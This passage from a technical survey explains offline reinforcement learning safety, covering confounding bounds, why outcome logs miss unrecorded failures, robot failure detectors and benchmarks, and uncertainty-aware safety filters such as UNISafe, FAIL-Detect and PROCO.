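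Longer episodes increase the uncertainty. Kausik and colleagues prove that a new policy's value can differ by $2\varepsilon H$ between two environments that produce identical data, where $H$ is the number of steps and a larger $\varepsilon$ means stronger confounding. No algorithm could tell the two environments apart, even with unlimited data.

The bounds are much narrower if the hidden factor influenced only one decision. Namkoong and colleagues used a sepsis simulator in which unrecorded illness affected only the initial choice whether to give antibiotics. Their method could show that antibiotics were the better choice for any assumed $\Gamma$ up to 5.6, while a simpler bound could show this only up to 1.75. They define $\Gamma$ by comparing two values of the hidden factor directly. That definition would give 16 for the ice log, so their numbers aren't comparable with those above.

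Bruns-Smith and Zhou allow confounding at every step but assume that the hidden factor is *memoryless*: it depends on the past only through the current recorded state. Analysts can partly test this by checking whether older measurements help predict the next state. A genetic condition or a patient's social circumstances would usually violate the assumption, and Bruns-Smith and Zhou recommend collecting better data in such cases instead of using their method.

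They also applied the method to MIMIC-III sepsis records. To choose a plausible limit, they removed each recorded variable in turn and measured how much the odds of treatment changed. This gave a limit of 1.42 at the 90th percentile and 2.48 at the 99th. As they raised the limit, the recommended treatment shifted from fluids towards vasopressors. They say the case study isn't a medical analysis. The calibration assumes that no hidden variable matters more than the recorded ones, which is hard to justify for a variable such as a doctor's overall impression of a patient.

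In the simulation with the aggressive treatment, their method raised the policy's value from −2.34 to at most −1.57, still below the moderate treatment's value of 0.

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoid choosing a limit at all. Their method, Causal DQN, needs to know only the lowest possible reward $a$. In each recorded step, the action that was taken gets its usual value, and every other action gets the worst reward followed by the worst next state:

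$$w(x)=\begin{cases}y+\gamma\max_{x'}Q(s',x') & \text{if } x \text{ was the recorded action}\\ a+\gamma\min_{s''}\max_{x'}Q(s'',x') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $y$ is the recorded reward and $s'$ the recorded next state. Averaging these targets gives a value that the best policy is guaranteed to match or exceed.

Causal DQN was tested on twelve Atari games with part of the screen hidden from the learner but not from the expert player who generated the data. In Pong, the expert hit the ball to the centre mainly when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so centre shots looked better than they were to a learner that couldn't see the opponent. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the expert scores 1, Causal DQN averaged 1.04, while ordinary Q-learning from the same expert averaged 0.10.

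Confounding probably explains only part of this gap. Ordinary Q-learning also scored just 0.13 when it learned from its own play on the masked screen, where its actions couldn't depend on anything hidden. A Pong player can win without seeing the opponent, so a good policy was possible without the missing information.

The same bound would rank the two actions in the wrong order on the ice log. If a safe run earns 1 and a crash earns 0, the bound guarantees at least $0.5\times0.67=0.335$ for "slow" and at least $0.5\times0.80=0.40$ for "fast". Both guarantees are correct, since the true values are 0.775 and 0.65, but a robot that chose the action with the higher guarantee would drive fast.

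### Penalising disagreement between possible worlds

*Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche and colleagues, 2023) builds several models that all fit the data and measures how much they disagree. Two such models fit the ice log perfectly. One has no hidden factor and predicts that always driving slowly would crash on 33% of runs and always driving fast on 20%. The other includes the ice and predicts 22.5% for slow driving and 35% for fast.

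They call the variance between the models' predictions *delphic uncertainty*, and unlike ordinary statistical error it doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. In practice, they train a set of neural networks, each of which assigns a hidden variable to every trajectory and uses it to predict both the actions and the returns. The learner then subtracts the disagreement $u_d$ from its usual target:

$$Q'_{\text{target}}(s,a)=Q_{\text{target}}(s,a)-\lambda\,u_d(s,a)$$

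The two ice models' predictions differ more for "fast", so it gets the larger penalty. But the variances are only 0.0056 for "fast" and 0.0028 for "slow", and "fast" is ahead by 0.13 in the log, so the penalty weight $\lambda$ would have to exceed about 45 to reverse the ranking. A different set of models could give "slow" the larger penalty. The method therefore depends on including models close enough to the truth and on choosing a suitable $\lambda$.

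In a sepsis simulator that hid each patient's diabetes status, delphic uncertainty was highest for vasopressors, the only treatment whose effects depended on diabetes. The method outperformed conservative Q-learning and imitation, by a larger margin when confounding was stronger.

Pace and colleagues then used records from more than 33,000 intensive-care stays. They hid up to 14 recorded variables from the learner and later used them to estimate how well each policy would do. Here $\Gamma$ is the largest ratio between the probabilities of the same treatment for two values of the hidden variable.

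| Hidden from the learner | $\Gamma$ | Imitation | Conservative Q-learning | Delphic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 variables | about 200 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 62.2 |
| Age | 48.2 | 64.7 | 64.4 | 66.5 |
| Neurological diagnosis | 29.1 | 61.8 | 59.6 | 65.7 |
| Surgical status | 3.2 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 66.8 |
| Nothing | 1 | 65.4 | 68.2 | 67.6 |

The method helped when the hidden variables strongly influenced treatment, but otherwise made little difference. Even with the penalty, hiding all 14 variables lowered the score by more than five points, so recording them would have helped more than correcting for their absence.

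Six clinicians also compared treatments for simulated patients without knowing which policy had proposed each one. Pace and colleagues report that the clinicians' judgments supported the same conclusion. But neither the clinicians nor the estimates could account for anything the hospital had not recorded.

### Can a label that only predicts failure still serve as a warning?

Like a copied outcome, a label that only predicts failure can still support an alarm as long as the same operator keeps driving in the same conditions. A supervisor who can't see the slope could infer that a slow run has an 80% chance of being on ice and send someone to spread grit. The alarm would be useful even though slow driving doesn't cause the failures.

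The label stops being useful if the supervisor responds to it by telling the operator to speed up, because the crash rate would then rise from 26.5% to 35%.

The warning can also be wrong when nobody acts on it. If a new operator can't see the ice and chooses speeds at random, slow runs will crash 22.5% of the time and fast runs 35%, although slow runs crashed more often in the log. Fast runs also crash more often in summer, when every run is on dry ground. A label that predicts failure without identifying its cause is therefore reliable only while the conditions and the way people choose actions stay the same.

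A learner that subtracts a risk score or a redistributed cost from the reward, or blocks actions that score above a threshold, is using a prediction to choose actions. A hospital could reasonably use such scores to decide which patients a doctor should see first, but it would need evidence that a drug causes harm before using them to decide whether to withhold it.

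## Why outcome labels miss failures that were never recorded

The delivery robot's log would contain nothing about the shortcut even if every ending in it were correct and no hidden ice distorted it. The labelling methods described so far learn from the failures that happened during recording. They protect against other failures only if the recorded ones are typical of those that matter.

A log can omit a kind of failure entirely. The robot's log has a label for crashes, but none for blocking a fire exit or running over someone's foot. A log can also omit one way of reaching a failure it does label, as this one omits the shortcut, which leads to a crash. Or the environment may have changed since the recordings. All four recorded slow trips reached the goal, but if someone leaves a pallet at the bottom of the ramp, driving slowly will end in a crash.

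If the data has no trips along a shortcut, recording a few would fill that gap. But if a pallet has since appeared on a route, more trips from before it arrived would only increase confidence in the wrong answer. When a kind of failure is missing from the data, more trips help only if a sensor or a person would notice it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly and for how long anyone looked for adverse effects before drawing conclusions from a count of zero.

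AI models that assign outcome labels can also miss failures. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how well 13 models could judge whether finished robot attempts had succeeded, using 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. Each model's score was its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on failures and its accuracy on successes, so guessing gives 0.5. On assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether two parts touch, no model scored above 0.60. When such a model labels a failure as a success, the failure is logged as safe.

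### Two worlds with the same log

Imagine a world B that matches the robot's world, A, except that the shortcut leads safely to the goal. In either world $M$, the probability of getting a particular log $D$ is

$$P_M(D)=\prod_{(s,a,s')\in D}\pi_\beta(a|s)\,T_M(s'|s,a)$$

where the product runs over the recorded steps and $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy. The transition probabilities $T_A$ and $T_B$ differ only for the shortcut, which appears in no recorded step. Every factor is therefore the same in both worlds, and $P_A(D)=P_B(D)$.

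A labelling rule that uses only the log must label the shortcut unsafe with the same probability $q$ in both worlds. It is therefore wrong with probability $1-q$ in world A and $q$ in world B, and at least one of these is 0.5 or more. Recording more trips doesn't change this if the behaviour policy never takes the shortcut.

The argument also works when the logs are nearly the same. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (2021) uses the fact that if two groups of environments produce almost the same distribution of datasets, no algorithm can reliably tell the groups apart. Every algorithm must then do badly in at least one environment. So it would barely help if the robot took the shortcut once in a million trips and the log contained a thousand trips.

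Actions missing from the data can also make a recorded action dangerous. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) gives a small example in which a learner can go left or right. Both choices are equally good for an agent that knows what to do next. But going right leads to a state whose actions don't appear in the data, and the learner may pick a very bad one there, so it should go left. A dead-end label would not mark "right" as unsafe, because going right is dangerous only for an agent that doesn't know what to do next.

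Not knowing which unrecorded action is harmful can substantially lower a learner's return. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) constructs a problem in which the data covers the best policy and the learner has only four candidate value functions. Two of the possible final actions never appear in the data, and one of them has a reward of −2. If the learner knew which one, a wrong first choice would lower its return by only a small amount $\Delta$. Because it doesn't know, it has to stick to the recorded final action, and guessing the first action lowers its return by about 0.5 on average. With $\Delta=0.01$ and enough states, it needs on the order of 10,000 samples to do better than guessing.

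### Information from outside the log

Something other than the log has to rule out one of the two worlds. One option is a *smoothness* assumption, which says that similar actions in similar states have similar results. If $p(x)$ is the risk of a state-action pair $x$ and $d$ measures how different two pairs are, the assumption might be

$$|p(x)-p(x')|\le L\,d(x,x')$$

Suppose an engineer compares slopes and surfaces, places the shortcut at a distance of 0.2 from the skid, and sets $L=2$. The skid has a risk of 1, so the shortcut must have a risk of at least $1 - 2 \times 0.2 = 0.6$. Another engineer, who compares width and lighting, might find the shortcut closer to a safe stretch of floor and conclude that its risk is low. Neither engineer can tell from the log which measure is right for the shortcut. Anyone who uses a neural network to estimate the risk of an unrecorded action relies on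 the same kind of assumption without writing it down.

Known dynamics can also distinguish between the worlds. A floor plan might show that the shortcut ends in a staircase, which rules out world B without any trips.

A stated rule, such as "stay on the marked route", forbids the shortcut whether or not the shortcut causes crashes. Rules can also cover kinds of failure that were never recorded, since someone can declare that blocking a fire exit counts as a failure before it happens. But a floor plan or a rule can go out of date just as a log can, and neither would account for the pallet unless someone updated it.

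### Thirty uses without a failure

An action that appears in the log only with good endings may still be dangerous. If it fails with probability $p$ each time, independently, the chance of $n$ safe uses in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, set this equal to $\alpha$ and solve for the highest failure rate that is still plausible:

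$$p_{\max}=1-\alpha^{1/n}$$

For 95% confidence, $\alpha=0.05$.

| Recorded uses, all safe | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | no bound |
| 4 | 53% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

In the second row, the four safe trips for "slow" on the ramp are compatible with a failure rate of 53%, slightly higher than the 50% recorded for "fast". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a simpler formula, $3/n$, for more than 30 uses. The log would need about 30,000 uses without a failure to show that an action fails less than once in 10,000 uses.

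These bounds apply to one action chosen in advance. A learner searches through many actions for ones that look safe, which makes mistakes more likely. Suppose 1,000 different actions each fail 5% of the time and the log contains 30 uses of each. About 215 of them will have no recorded failures, and a learner that minimises recorded risk will prefer them.

The formula also assumes that the uses are independent and that the failure rate stays the same. Thirty trips on one dry afternoon are weak evidence of how well the robot would perform in the rain.

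### How avoiding failures leads away from the data

A robot that can use either of two corridors might have a log of 1,000 trips along the main corridor, with ten crashes, and 20 trips along the back corridor, with none. Labels based on recorded outcomes give the main corridor a risk of 1% and the back corridor a risk of 0%, so a policy that avoids labelled risk always takes the back corridor.

Suppose the back corridor's true crash rate is 10%. Twenty safe trips in a row would still happen about 12% of the time. The old behaviour had an expected crash rate of about 1.2%, but the new policy will crash on 10% of its trips. The label for the back corridor was just as wrong under the old behaviour, but it mattered less because only 2% of trips went that way.

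Levine and colleagues describe this shift as a basic difficulty of offline learning, since a policy can improve on the recorded behaviour only by acting differently. They also set aside what happens when the data lacks examples of good behaviour, since an offline algorithm can't collect them. An offline algorithm can't collect missing examples of danger either.

Careful operators make the problem worse because they leave few failures to learn from. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, prove a simple result about data in which each situation always comes with the same action. Any predictor $f(x,a)$ of the outcome can then be replaced by one that ignores the action,

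$$h(x)=f(x,\pi(x))$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the action the operator always takes in situation $x$. Both predictors fit the data equally well. If an operator always drives slowly on the ramp, a model can predict every recorded outcome perfectly without learning that speed matters. A trained network may still learn this from other slopes, but nothing in the ramp data requires it to.

Xu and colleagues found a similar problem on a real robot arm. They adapted a *world model*, a network that predicts the robot's camera images after a series of actions, using only successful attempts at moving a cup. They then gave it action sequences that had failed when the arm carried them out. For 65 of 71 failures, the predicted images were closer to a recorded success than to the recorded failure. This measure probably exaggerates the problem. On a separate set of 15 failures, the measure classed 13 of the model's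 predictions as successes, while most human raters classed only eight that way. Eight in 15 is still a high error rate for a model that people might use to check whether an action is safe.

Careful operators also rarely need to recover from trouble, so their data contains few recoveries. Wang and Zhang's viability theorem requires recorded ways out of every state it covers. Data from reckless behaviour isn't necessarily better, since Zhang and colleagues found that when a learner ignored safety, its failures were too similar to one another.

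### Why a held-out test can miss the problem

Researchers usually test labels by holding out part of the log, training on the rest and checking the predictions on the held-out part. A random fifth of the corridor log would contain about four trips along the back corridor, all safe, so a predicted risk of 0 would match all four. Even if they checked against the true crash rates, the error in the back corridor's label would add only 0.2 percentage points to the average error, because the log contains so few trips there, compared with ten points under the new policy.

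The shortcut appears in neither part of the delivery robot's log, so a held-out test can't detect a wrong label for it. The test can't detect the pallet either, because both parts were recorded before the change. Repeating the split many times would measure the random error more precisely, but it would not add any missing failures.

A shared source can also make a failure detector look better than it is. FailBench includes two datasets released by the developers of Guardian, a model trained to detect robot failures. Guardian scored 0.85 on one, the highest of all 13 models, and 0.74 on the other. It averaged only about 0.60 on the other eleven datasets that contain both successes and failures.

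Not every specialist model had this advantage on its own developers' data. RoboFAC scored only 0.53 there because it classified almost everything as a failure. Navasardyan and colleagues could compare five specialists with their original, general-purpose versions, and all five did worse. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which had no special training in detecting robot failures, had the highest average score of any model, at 0.77.

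These models only had to judge finished attempts. Labelling an earlier step as unsafe also requires predicting what will happen next, so there is little reason to expect it to generalise to new sources more easily.

### Unsupported treatments in a clinical benchmark

In *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (November 2026), Alif, Mustari and Afrin measured how much missing data affects conclusions about sepsis treatment. They studied ICU-Sepsis, a simulated environment with 713 patient states and 25 treatments that other researchers had built from MIMIC-III records. A treatment counts as *supported* in a state if it appears there more than 20 times in the records. Only 2,238 of the 17,825 state-treatment pairs qualify, so the benchmark must use made-up results for the other 87%.

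By default, it assumes that an unsupported treatment works like the average of the supported treatments in the same state. An optional setting assumes instead that the patient dies. With the default, choosing treatments at random gives a survival rate of 78.0%, almost the same as the doctors' 78.2%. With the optional setting, the survival rate falls to 0.8% for random treatment and 41.6% for the doctors. The doctors' rate falls so far because the simulated version of their policy uses at least one unsupported treatment in 47.6% of stays.

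Alif and colleagues recommend reporting an interval instead of choosing one rule. If $J_{\text{death}}(\pi)$ is a policy's survival rate under the death rule and $p_\pi$ is its chance of ever using an unsupported treatment, its true survival rate $J(\pi)$ must satisfy

$$J_{\text{death}}(\pi)\ \le\ J(\pi)\ \le\ J_{\text{death}}(\pi)+p_\pi$$

if the benchmark's figures for supported treatments are correct. At the upper end, every patient who receives an unsupported treatment survives. The upper end drops to the survival rate under the averaging rule if unsupported treatments have *no hidden benefit*, meaning that they are no better than the average of the supported ones. One policy is certain to beat another if its lower end is above the other's upper end.

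The same method works on the delivery robot. A policy that takes the shortcut on 20% of trips and otherwise drives slowly has a success rate between 80% and 100%, so it must beat a policy that always drives fast and succeeds 50% of the time. But we can't tell from the log whether it beats a policy that drives fast on 20% of trips and succeeds 90% of the time. In the robot's actual environment it does worse, because its true success rate is 80%.

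The researchers tested how often the intervals settle a comparison by using 20 learning methods to produce 50 policies from each of 50 simulated datasets. Policies that use only supported treatments are easy to rank because each has a single value. The table covers the harder comparisons, in which at least one policy might use an unsupported treatment.

| Assumption about unsupported treatments | Comparisons settled |
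|---|---|
| No hidden benefit | 46.3% |
| Up to a tenth of the largest possible hidden benefit | 24.9% |
| None | 6.6% |

In a separate set of 19 policies, none was certain to beat random treatment without an assumption, because the interval for survival under random treatment reached 99.7%. This is an extreme case, since nobody believes that random treatment saves almost everyone, but that belief comes from medical knowledge, not from the supported part of the benchmark.

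The method was tested on a sepsis simulator whose true probabilities are known. With the exact probabilities for supported treatments, all 152,237 certified comparisons were correct. When those probabilities were estimated from simulated records, 10.6% of certified comparisons were wrong, mostly because of ordinary estimation errors for supported treatments. Hiding the patients' diabetes status raised the error rate to 43.7%. The intervals therefore account for treatments missing from the records, but not for small samples or confounding.

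Allowing for small samples made the intervals too wide to be useful. With a 95% guarantee, they covered 94% of the possible range on the sepsis simulator and left every comparison unresolved. The threshold of more than 20 records is low for this purpose, since 21 uses without a death are compatible with a death rate of 13%.

Alif and colleagues stress that a treatment isn't unsafe just because doctors rarely gave it. The death rule shows how bad outcomes could be, so using it as a safety label would be a mistake.

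### Can knowledge of one failure transfer to another?

A neural network may provide useful information about the shortcut even though the robot never took it. If its training data includes other robots crashing on steep, wet slopes, it may predict a crash on a shortcut that is also steep and wet. *SAFE*'s monitor, for example, worked nearly as well on unseen tasks as on familiar ones. This doesn't contradict the two-worlds argument, because the prediction relies on a smoothness assumption learned where the outcomes were known, and that assumption still has to hold for the shortcut.

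Evidence is mixed on whether failure detectors work outside the data they were trained on. *I-FailSense* (2025) reports that a detector trained on failures in one simulated environment also worked well in others. On real robots, however, it did best when its failure-detection layers learned only from real failures, and the paper suggests that simulated failures may have hindered them. A version trained on simulated data later scored 0.50, the same as guessing, when tested across FailBench's many sources.

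Xu and colleagues tested transfer more directly. They altered successful action sequences from one group of simulated tasks, called Goal, ran the altered sequences to see which failed, and trained a world model on the results. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the model's predictions separated successes from failures.

| Test tasks | Without the altered sequences | With them |
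|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.495 | 0.743 |
| Spatial | 0.522 | 0.629 |
| Object | 0.466 | 0.587 |
| LIBERO-10 | 0.483 | 0.493 |

Some of the knowledge transferred to two other groups of tasks, but almost none to the last. On the real arm, training on failures with a cup did not clearly help with a cube. Navasardyan and colleagues cite evidence that monitors like *SAFE*'s also lose accuracy when a familiar task has new lighting, clutter, objects or wording of the instructions.

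A convincing test would leave an entire kind of failure, route or site out of training, then check the labels for those cases against independently established outcomes. It would also need to include unfamiliar situations that are safe. Otherwise a detector could get a perfect score by labelling everything new a failure, an approach *SAFE* argues is too restrictive for robots that often face new tasks.

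The number of held-out failure types matters more than the number of episodes. If a detector recognised all five held-out types, the formula for zero events would still give an upper bound of 45% on the share of other types it misses. That bound assumes that the five were a random sample of the failures that matter, but researchers can hold out only the types they already know about.

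## Guarding against failures that the data does not contain

The delivery robot's log would contain the same ten trips whether the shortcut always led to a crash or led safely to the goal. But the robot still has to do something when it reaches the shortcut. It could avoid everything the log doesn't cover, follow a hand-written rule, or try the shortcut under supervision. Any of these might prevent a failure that isn't labelled in the log. They can also make a robot refuse safe actions or do its job badly, because an unfamiliar action isn't necessarily dangerous.

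### Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

A *safety filter* checks each action that a policy proposes and replaces the ones that look dangerous. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) introduces UNISafe, a filter for robots that rely on cameras. UNISafe uses a world model, which compresses the camera images into a list of numbers $z$, the *latent state*, and predicts how each action will change $z$. A filter that works on these compressed states is called a *latent safety filter*. A classifier $\ell(z)$, trained on step-by-step failure labels, is negative for states that look like failures and positive for the rest.

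The model can wrongly predict that a dangerous action will end safely. Seo and his co-authors give the example of a simulated car whose training images never showed it entering a certain danger zone. The model predicted that a car driving into the zone would jump to a safe place, so a filter that relied on this prediction would let the car continue.

UNISafe therefore also measures how reliable each prediction is. It trains five or ten additional networks, each from a different random starting point, to predict the next latent state. They tend to agree where they had plenty of data and disagree where they had little. Each network $k$ outputs a bell curve $f_k$, with a best guess and a spread, and the uncertainty is

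$$u=H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}f_k\Big)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(f_k)$$

where the entropy $H$ measures how spread out a distribution is. The subtraction removes randomness that all the networks expect. Suppose two networks' best guesses for where a block will land are 4 cm apart. If each expects to be off by about 1 cm, then $u$ is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two networks. If each expects to be off by about 4 cm, $u$ is only 0.12, because the gap is no larger than the noise they both predict.

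The measure depends on both the state and the action, because the model can predict a normal-looking state after an action that its training data doesn't cover. In one test, a filter that checked only whether the predicted state resembled states in the data recognised 56% of unsafe states, while a filter of the same type that checked the state and action together recognised 87%.

### Setting the threshold

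UNISafe uses *conformal prediction* to set the threshold $\varepsilon$ above which a prediction counts as unreliable. This method uses held-out examples to calculate a threshold that a new example from the same source will stay below with a chosen probability. It doesn't assume any particular shape for the distribution.

The guarantee comes from ranking a new trajectory's score among those of held-out trajectories. For a robot that plays the block-stacking game Jenga, Seo and colleagues held out 30 trajectories and scored each by the level of uncertainty that 90% of its steps stayed below. If a new trajectory comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 31 possible ranks. Setting the threshold at the 28th smallest of the 30 scores therefore gives the new score a 28/31 chance (about 90%) of not exceeding it.

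On at least 90% of ordinary trajectories, UNISafe will wrongly flag no more than 10% of the steps as unfamiliar. This limits false alarms, but it doesn't guarantee that UNISafe will detect any particular share of unfamiliar steps, let alone dangerous ones.

The next step joins the known failures to the unreliable predictions in a single safety margin:

$$\tilde\ell(z,u)=\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\varepsilon-u)\}$$

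where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The margin is negative if the state looks like a failure or the uncertainty exceeds the threshold. UNISafe then looks ahead in the same way as the barrier functions described earlier, with a discount factor:

$$V(z)=(1-\gamma)\,\tilde\ell+\gamma\min\{\tilde\ell,\ \max_a V(z')\}$$

A state counts as unsafe if every way forward leads to a known failure or to something the model can't predict. UNISafe learns safety values and a fallback policy from short imagined runs inside the world model. When the robot is operating, the fallback policy takes over if a proposed action leads to a value near or below zero.

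For the delivery robot, this would probably give the same labels as the table of dead-end values with a starting value of −1. It would rule out both the shortcut and the skid, whether or not the untried actions are dangerous.

### How much protection, and at what price

The clearest test used a simulated Dubins car that had to avoid a round obstacle. The researchers started with 1,000 expert trajectories that never came too close to it, then added random driving, some of which hit the obstacle. They compared UNISafe with LatentSafe, a filter that uses only the known failures. The table shows balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%.

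| Random trajectories added | Failures in the data | LatentSafe | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 79% | 93% |
| 50 | 1.1% | 84% | 93% |
| 100 | 1.9% | 75% | 92% |
| 500 | 6.7% | 97% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 11.3% | 97% | 97% |

UNISafe was useful even with no recorded failures, and adding a few improved it considerably. Once the data covered the failures well, measuring uncertainty added nothing. With 50 random trajectories, UNISafe kept the car safe from 97% of starting positions and LatentSafe from 98%. From 181 difficult positions, where the car was heading for the obstacle, UNISafe kept it safe 82% of the time and LatentSafe 63%.

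The main objection to treating the unfamiliar as unsafe is that some unfamiliar situations are safe, as this experiment shows. The area outside the car's usual square was safe but missing from the data, so UNISafe would have prevented the car from going there, even to escape the obstacle. The researchers avoided this by using the car's true position to turn off the uncertainty penalty outside the square, which they could do only because they already knew that the area was safe.

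In a harder task, a simulated robot arm had to pull out the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The results cover 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained only on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
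| UNISafe with a cruder uncertainty measure | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe reduced failures by ten percentage points compared with LatentSafe, but unfinished attempts rose by seven points and successes by only four. It also overrode five times as many actions, and the results don't show how many of those would have been harmless. The cruder measure, which doesn't subtract the expected noise, prevented slightly more failures but left over a quarter of attempts unfinished. With a different policy, trained to imitate 200 safe trajectories, UNISafe cut failures from 44% to 15%, but unfinished attempts rose from 4% to 28%. An unfinished attempt does little harm when the task is pulling out a block, but failing to treat a patient could be as bad as giving the wrong treatment.

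On a real robot arm playing Jenga, the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had knocked the tower over. The tower fell 8% of the time with UNISafe and 82% with LatentSafe. Because every sequence was dangerous, the test couldn't measure how often either method refuses actions needlessly.

In UNISafe, a separate rule halts the robot if even the fallback action leads to an uncertain prediction. The robot kept working when the target block had a new colour that the model could handle, and halted when the scene looked very different. UNISafe therefore rejects new situations only when its networks' predictions disagree.

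### Lowering the value of unrecorded states

Conservative Q-learning is a simpler way to discourage unfamiliar actions, because it lowers their values without measuring uncertainty. When Seo and colleagues used it to train a filter for the block task, 33% of attempts failed, more than with LatentSafe. They explain that the penalty on unfamiliar actions shifts the values, so zero no longer separates safe states from unsafe ones, and they had to choose a new threshold using held-out data.

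Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, try to keep zero meaningful. They train a barrier $B$ to be positive at recorded safe states and negative at recorded unsafe ones. From each safe state $x$, they also sample random actions $v$, use a learned model to predict the resulting states $x'_v$, and add a penalty

$$\frac{w}{|\mathcal X_{\text{safe}}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal X_{\text{safe}}}\tau\ln\sum_v\exp\big(B(x'_v)/\tau\big)$$

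where $\mathcal X_{\text{safe}}$ is the set of recorded safe states, $w$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\tau$ controls how strongly it targets the highest values. If three sampled actions lead to values of 2, 0 and 0 and $\tau=1$, the first receives 79% of the downward push. The rest of the training loss holds recorded safe states above zero, but nothing holds up a state that appears nowhere in the data. When the filter is in use, it chooses the action closest to the proposed one that doesn't let the barrier fall too quickly.

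By contrast, the offline barrier from Tayal and colleagues learns only from recorded actions. Their method doesn't deliberately lower the barrier's values at unrecorded states, where the network's estimates could still be too high. Tabbara and Sibai lower these values, even at unrecorded states that are safe. They report that their filter kept four simulated systems safer than existing methods did, with little effect on performance. The filter needs a safe or unsafe label for each recorded state, which a log of how each run ended doesn't provide.

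An older method, in-distribution barrier functions, learns only from safe trajectories. It samples random actions and labels the resulting state unsafe if a policy trained to imitate the data would rarely have chosen that action. This can mislabel a familiar, safe state as unsafe when a rare recovery manoeuvre leads straight back to it.

### Learning only from successes

A robot can fail in many ways, even at a simple task. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a single policy for placing a square on a peg. In different runs, it dropped the square early, dropped it late, left it tilted or never picked it up. The paper's detector, FAIL-Detect, learns what successful runs look like and raises an alarm when a run stops resembling them, so it doesn't need examples of every failure.

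The first stage turns each observation $O$, which combines camera features with the robot's joint positions, into a score. In the version that worked best, a network $f$ learns to move observations from successful demonstrations towards random noise $Z$ in a straight line:

$$f\big(O+s(Z-O),\,s\big)\approx Z-O,\qquad 0\le s\le1$$

The detector scores a new observation by taking one step, $\hat Z=O+f(O,0)$, and computing the squared length $\|\hat Z\|^2$. The network has learned to map familiar observations close to the centre of the noise. It was never trained on unfamiliar ones, so they often end up much further away.

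The second stage uses conformal prediction to set a threshold that changes during a run. The threshold at each moment is the average score from one group of successful runs plus a margin calculated from another group. If conditions stay the same, at most about 5% of new successful runs should ever cross it.

Xu and colleagues tested several scores on four simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a towel and wiping up a spill. The best score in each setting averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the best score was chosen after the results were known. The version described above was the most consistent.

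FAIL-Detect also raised its first alarm, on average, well before a successful run would usually have finished. STAC, an earlier detector that looks for contradictions between successive plans, was much slower. On a task where successful runs averaged 151 steps, its first alarm came at step 352 on average. Giving STAC a threshold that changes over time, like FAIL-Detect's, brought this forward to step 119.

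The researchers measured these times from the start of the run, so the averages don't show whether the alarms came early enough to prevent a failure. In their examples, the alarm sounded when a part slipped from the gripper or two arms dropped a hammer. An alarm at that point is soon enough to stop the robot from continuing, but it marks the moment of failure rather than the earlier step that caused it.

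False alarms became a serious problem when conditions changed. In one test, a robot trained only with white and grey towels had to wipe up a spill with a green one, and one policy still succeeded in 76% of runs. But when thresholds were set using only runs under the original conditions, most detectors raised too many false alarms on the changed real-robot tasks, sometimes flagging nearly every run. Xu and his co-authors suggest that some of the successes were so slow or jerky that they should perhaps count as failures. Resetting the threshold with successful runs from the new conditions can help, but the robot must first operate under those conditions without a reliable alarm.

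Leaving out recorded failures can also make a filter less effective. In the block task above, the filter trained only on successes let 28% of attempts fail, compared with 20% for UNISafe. UNISafe had twice as many trajectories, so the missing failures may not explain the whole difference.

### Turning a stated rule into imagined violations

A system may not need examples of unsafe behaviour if someone can say what counts as unsafe. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents PROCO, a method designed for data with few or no violations. Such data is common when a supervisor stops a robot just before each collision.

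PROCO first gives a language model the safety rule, a description of the robot's sensors and an instruction to be a little more cautious than the rule requires. The language model writes a short program that labels any state as safe or unsafe. PROCO then checks the program against recorded data. The program must flag as unsafe all the known unsafe samples in the check, of which there are up to 100, and between 10% and 30% of the recorded safe states. If the program fails either test, the language model gets the results and tries again, up to ten times.

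In one task, the rule was that a robot within 0.3 metres of a hazard was unsafe. The first program flagged only 2% of the safe states. The second extended the distance to 0.6 metres and flagged 40%. The final version used 0.45 metres.

PROCO also trains several networks on the log to predict the result of each action. Starting from recorded states, it imagines slightly altered actions and keeps the imagined steps that the program labels as violations. It then learns which states can stay safe, using a cautious version of the recursion for feasible states:

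$$Q(s,a)=(1-\gamma)h(s)+\gamma\max\Big\{h(s),\ \max_{s'\in\hat T(s,a)}\min_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big\}$$

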